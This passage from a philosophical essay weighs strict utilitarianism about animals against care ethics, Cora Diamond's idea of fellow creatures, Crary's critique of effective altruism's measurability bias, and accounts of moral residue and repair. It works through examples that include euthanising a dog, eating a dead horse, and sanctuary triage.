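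Two-level utilitarians can reply that people should follow the rule "if you take in a dog, look after it", perhaps with a limit on the cost, because dogs do better when each has somebody devoted to it and would do badly if owners dropped them whenever a charity offered better value. But suppose the woman is very old herself, will never keep another dog, and can be sure that nobody will learn what she did with the money. Her loyalty would then do hardly any more good, yet most people who thought she owed her dog the operation will think she still owes it.

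Pettigrew, in *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, offers a different reply. He accepts that people may give extra weight to those close to them, and points out that a small weight on a great good can still exceed a large weight on a small one. If the woman counts her own dog's year ten times over, the strangers' dogs still win by 60 to 10. (Anyone who uses such weights has given up equal consideration, so this reply defends effective altruism better than it defends strict utilitarianism.)

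Pettigrew's main example is Singer's decision to pay for the care of his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. When an interviewer asked in 1999 how this fitted his principles, Singer said it was "probably not the best use you could make of my money". Carol Adams thinks the care was plainly right and that Singer could have justified it by his love and responsibility for his mother. Pettigrew thinks Singer would have agreed that these things mattered. But at £800 a week, five years in a British nursing home cost about £200,000, which by effective altruists' estimates would prevent the deaths of fifty children. Critics accuse effective altruists of looking at suffering from no one's point of view, but in Pettigrew's experience they look at it from everyone's, and are as dismayed by a stranger's suffering as other people are by a friend's.

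He adds that rich people keep inequality going when they look after only their own rich circle. Dogs face a similar inequality. Under a morality based on owners' responsibilities, a dog with a devoted and wealthy owner may get a $3,000 operation, while a stray gets nothing because it has no owner.

This shows that the woman's choice has a downside she should face, but not what she owes her dog, because a weight of ten turns the relationship back into a quantity, and care ethicists deny that it is one. Pettigrew grants that a utilitarian can never commit unreservedly to a relative. He thinks this would hardly matter if she seldom had to choose between her family and fifty strangers, but a wealthy person today faces that choice all the time.

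### Why nobody eats the dead

After the old dog dies, the woman could save some chickens by feeding his meat to her other pets, or eating it herself, if it were safe. Hardly anyone would do this, although a dead dog has no interests that she could harm.

Cora Diamond, the philosopher who teased Singer about the lamb in the road, starts from the same fact about people. Diamond (1978) notes in *Eating Meat and Eating People* that we don't eat our dead, even when lightning or a car has killed them and their flesh would be first class. We don't eat amputated limbs either, so our reason can't be that we respect the interests of the dead. A utilitarian may say that the practice would distress the living. Diamond agrees that it would, but thinks this explanation is backwards. In her view, a person is not something to eat, and that is why the idea distresses people.

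Diamond finds the same pattern elsewhere. People hold a funeral for a baby who lived for two days but not for a puppy, and no difference in their mental capacities explains why. In Charles Dickens's novel *Hard Times*, the schoolmaster Gradgrind calls a pupil "Girl number twenty". Diamond says that giving people names is one of the ways we come to see them as people at all, and that denying the girl her name is therefore unlike cheating her out of an inheritance, which she has an interest in getting. Pets get some of this treatment, since we name them, talk to them and let them into the house, and someone who ate her pets would not have pets in the same sense.

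Diamond was herself a vegetarian when she criticized Singer's argument. Singer asks people to think of themselves as one species of animal among others and to give similar interests equal weight. In her view, only human beings have obligations, and they learn what a human being is through practices that set people apart from animals. Trying to help animals by abolishing that distinction, she argues, destroys the sense of obligation that leads people to help them.

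Diamond would appeal instead to the idea of an animal as a fellow creature, meaning a being that is mortal like us, lives a life of its own, and might be sought out as company, rather than a member of a biological category. People who see animals this way may feed a bird in winter out of something like charity, or give a hunted deer a sporting chance out of something like fairness. They often eat animals too. One of Diamond's friends raised his own pigs, gave them quite a good life, and shot and butchered them with a neighbour's help. But seeing an animal as a fellow creature is incompatible with treating it as a mere stage in the production of meat.

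Diamond takes her model of how such a view changes conduct from George Orwell. He had gone to fight in the Spanish Civil War to shoot Fascists, but he could not fire at a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to see the man as someone like himself rather than as a Fascist, though he had learned nothing new about how much the man could suffer.

A Norwegian case shows how much people's reactions to eating an animal can differ from adding up harms. *Fish as fellow creatures* (Winther and Myskja, 2023) describes an 18-year-old whose horse, Drifting Speed, had an incurable disease. She thought she might as well use the meat, so she cooked some and posted a picture of the meal. Strangers called her a murderer and sent her death threats. A strict utilitarian would say she did well, since the horse was dying anyway and each meal could replace one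 made from a farmed animal. The utilitarian would count only the outrage as a harm, and would consider that outrage mistaken.

That is consistent, but it explains the ban on eating pets or people only as a custom that happens to spare feelings. If everyone stopped minding, the utilitarian would have no objection left. Her best defence is to accept this and say that there is nothing more to explain. McMahan, who criticised Singer's replies on replaceability, takes a similar line although he isn't a utilitarian. *Our Fellow Creatures* (McMahan, 2005) defends moral individualism, the view that how we should treat an individual depends on its own characteristics and not on its species. He notes that some cultures have eaten their dead as a mark of respect, and that plenty of people do bury puppies and hamsters. He also asks why we should keep a practice over a principle when the two conflict.

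Winther and Myskja answer that people can revise their concepts from within. Norwegian fish farmers call living salmon "biomass" and count their deaths in tonnes. But many fishermen think it wrong to leave a fish gasping in a bucket, so they kill it at once. Someone who pays attention to fish, helped by research on salmon behavior, may come to see them as fellow creatures and no longer be able to call them biomass.

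That is a reasonable account of how people's views change, but it depends on someone paying attention. Diamond notes that the word "vermin" can exclude an animal from the class of fellow creatures, and the rats in the grain store are excluded in this way. A utilitarian counts a rat's pain even if nobody has ever felt fellowship with rats. Diamond makes a good case that interests don't explain why we refuse to eat people, but a weaker one that whatever does explain it will protect the animals people find hardest to like.

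### Institutions that are hard to count

The critics in the Adams, Crary and Gruen collection also object to how donors act on their calculations, a complaint that began over funding. According to EcoLit Books' *Book Review*, scholars and activists at a 2020 animal rights conference described sanctuaries that had lost funding because donors now thought it "ineffective" to feed and care for animals.

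Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, examined the nine groups that received Animal Charity Evaluators' two highest ratings in 2019. At least eight worked on farmed animals. The evaluator's reason was that farmers kill 3,400 animals for every dog or cat that dies in a shelter. Six of those eight groups mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two aimed to change the system. The evaluator said it was more confident in its estimates of short-term improvements than in those of long-term change.

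Crary calls this measurability bias. A donor can count hens that have left cages, but not the effects of vegans in a Black neighbourhood spending years talking to people at churches and street markets, or of activists in a poorer country resisting the arrival of factory farms. If donations go to what can be counted, the companies that profit from confining animals keep their power, and reforms may even help those companies last. Aan (2026) likewise complains that utilitarian activism produces top-down solutions without addressing the foundations of the problem.

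One essay in the collection gives an example from India, where some hens still roam freely all their lives. Campaigners there recommend cage-free eggs, many of which come from factory farms. A well-meaning city shopper may therefore switch from traditional eggs to eggs from hens kept in much worse conditions.

Effective altruists mostly treat these as mistakes in the sums. Sebo and Singer have argued that donors should assess anything that has consequences, including the joint efforts of a whole movement, and should use history and political theory where experiments can't help. Suppose a donor has $10,000. A corporate campaign will get 20,000 hens out of cages with it. A movement for a legal ban would free ten million hens if it succeeded. The movement is the better choice if the donation raises its chance of success by more than

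20,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.2%

A strict utilitarian who ignored the ban because she couldn't measure its chances would be treating an unknown probability as zero, an error by her own standards. Pettigrew adds that effective altruists already spend heavily on tiny chances of a very good distant future, so they can hardly reject radical politics for being unlikely to succeed. He thinks reformers and revolutionaries can both respond rationally to the available evidence.

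A forum post, *Measurability is doubly important in animal advocacy*, defends counting more firmly. Oppressed people can lead their own movement and will notice if it fails them, but chickens can't sit on a charity's board or complain about its strategy. Unless someone measures results, donors have only the opinions of the people asking for money. The post accepts that advocates also need ways to track long-term changes in attitudes. This is a good argument for measuring what one can, but it doesn't remove the bias toward whatever is easiest to measure.

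The disagreement is partly about facts. Animal Rising, in *Are we wrong to stop factory farms?*, defends local campaigns against new farms, arguing that they build the political will to end factory farming, and accuses its critics of assuming that demand for meat will hardly change. Better evidence could show which side is right. Weltman, reviewing *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, finds it hard to tell whether many of the essays reject effectiveness as a goal or just dispute what is effective. The chapters on Esther and Fred, for example, sometimes say that evaluators underrate how much such animals help the cause, and sometimes that evaluators are wrong to ask how much they help.

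Crary rejects the goal of doing the most good. She follows the philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought that promoting welfare is one aim within morality, alongside others such as giving people what we owe them. Crary says that when justice requires an act that does less for welfare, the result is not morally worse, so it makes no sense to rank every option by how much good it does. That is difficult to accept if a donor's just choice leaves a million more hens in cages, because those hens are worse off whatever the donor owed to anyone else.

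Still, Crary has identified something that no correction to the sums would restore. Flocke, in *New article on the repugnant conclusion*, argues that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare could end up favouring factory farms if the animals' lives there were good on balance. Flocke doesn't claim that they are. But if hens in a vast shed were slightly better off than if they had never existed, a strict utilitarian with no better use for the resources would have to approve of the shed on the total view. People who think it unjust to breed and confine animals for profit would object just as much. A strict utilitarian can account well for the suffering that institutions cause, but cannot count injustice as bad in itself.

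### What is left after a justified killing

Critics and utilitarians sometimes agree about what to do but disagree about how to feel afterwards. In *Killing the Things You Love* (2026), Rypel describes the death of Sipsey, a dog who had lived with him for over 15 years. By the end she was deaf, anxious and incontinent. A vet had suggested counting her good and bad days, and most had become bad. When the vet came to the house, Rypel called Sipsey to the fireplace for the first injection, and she hobbled across at once, trusting him completely. He believes he made the right choice, but he can't forget how she looked at him.

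The vet's advice is close to a hedonist's calculation. Suppose a dog has ten good days and 60 equally bad ones left. Killing her painlessly spares her 50 bad days on balance, so by this count she loses nothing overall. Rypel's discomfort is what philosophers call moral residue, rather than doubt about the result. Like Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus, whom he cites, he thinks guilt or regret can properly remain when someone has had to sacrifice one obligation to another.

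A utilitarian can explain much of it. Rypel misses his dog, and his grief counts as a loss to him. He also admits that, for his own sake, he probably kept Sipsey alive too long, so he has an ordinary mistake to regret. Any further guilt may be useful, as Hare described, because it keeps people from breaking good rules lightly.

But if a pill could take away the owner's guilt and leave her just as careful with her next dog, a strict utilitarian should recommend it. Many people would refuse it, because they would feel that they no longer understood what they had done to an animal who trusted them. The utilitarian has explained why regret is useful, but these people think it accurately reflects what happened.

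Regret can also lead to a duty to make amends. Emmerman-Mazner (2012), in *Beyond the Basic/Nonbasic Interests Distinction*, develops a feminist approach to conflicts between humans and other animals, using chicken soup as an example. Philosophers usually say that a chicken's basic interest in not suffering outweighs a person's interest in a tasty meal. But the soup may be her grandmother's and part of a Jewish family tradition, so giving it up may mean losing more than a flavour. Emmerman-Mazner objects to ranking the two interests in the abstract, though she doesn't conclude that the chicken should lose. She argues that when harm to one party is unavoidable, whoever causes it must undertake moral repair.

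For the granddaughter, repair might mean cooking with her grandmother until they have a chicken-free soup that both are willing to pass on. For the household with rats, it might mean saving for a lidded drum, so that nobody has to kill rats next year. These acts resemble offsetting but are done for a different reason. Suppose two neighbours each have $100 to spare, and only one of them has killed any rats. A strict utilitarian tells both to send the money wherever it will do the most good. A believer in repair thinks that having killed rats gives that neighbour a further reason to help them.

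The utilitarian might welcome a custom of making amends, since people who expect to have to make up for harm will do less of it. But this again explains only why the custom is useful. She can also object that, as with offsetting, the rats that benefit are not the ones that died. And the harm in the soup was avoidable, because the family could have eaten something else. If the granddaughter cooks a chicken every Friday and makes amends every Saturday, making amends has become another excuse for eating chicken.

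### When the numbers differ greatly

Utilitarians object in turn that these critics say too little about what to do when animals' interests conflict. Suppose the manager of a sanctuary has $20,000, enough to treat either one pig for cancer or 200 hens for an infection that will otherwise kill them. She has named them all, they all depend on her, and she sees them all as fellow creatures. She can learn what each animal needs by paying attention to it, but not which animals to treat. Nor can she decide by considering her responsibilities, since she has the same responsibility to every animal there.

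Pettigrew observes that people whose official morality forbids trade-offs usually allow them in practice, such as when killing one person would certainly save a billion. They then need to say whether saving a thousand people would also justify the killing, or saving 200 hens, and an appeal to sympathy doesn't answer that. As he puts it, anyone who sympathizes with all who suffer but can't afford to help them all needs some method of choosing.

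Diamond's view leaves a similar gap. *Fellow Creatures in Diamond’s Moral Philosophy* discusses the charge that her approach is quietist, or leaves things as they are, and the difficulty of turning it into politics. Two people may see stoats and kiwis as fellow creatures and still disagree about whether to set the traps. Crary tells donors to support people who understand the economic forces behind factory farming, which rules out some projects but doesn't settle how to divide a budget among the rest. Emmerman-Mazner acknowledges the problem most openly. She doubts that any theory can fully reconcile strong duties to animals with everything that matters in human lives, and claims only that some ways of handling the conflict are better than others.

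Critics can answer that an exact method doesn't help without figures to put into it. A utilitarian who doesn't know whether wild mice have good lives gets no more guidance about farmland than Diamond does. Critics can also say that judgment is a kind of guidance. A mother with two sick children divides her night between them without a formula, and nobody thinks she is acting at random.

Some of these critics can still take numbers into account. The sanctuary manager can treat the hens because there are 200 of them, and still deny that she should have sold the pig to pay for 200 more. She would use numbers to choose among animals she is equally responsible for, but would not let them cancel a responsibility she already has. That position is coherent, though it needs a limit, since few people would keep to it if selling one pig could save a million hens.

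It also suits someone who knows her animals. An official deciding whether to require stunning for farmed shrimp or larger cages for hens has no relationship with any of them and can't attend to them one at a time. Care and fellow feeling give the official no reason to start with one group rather than the other unless the official compares how many animals there are and how badly each one suffers.
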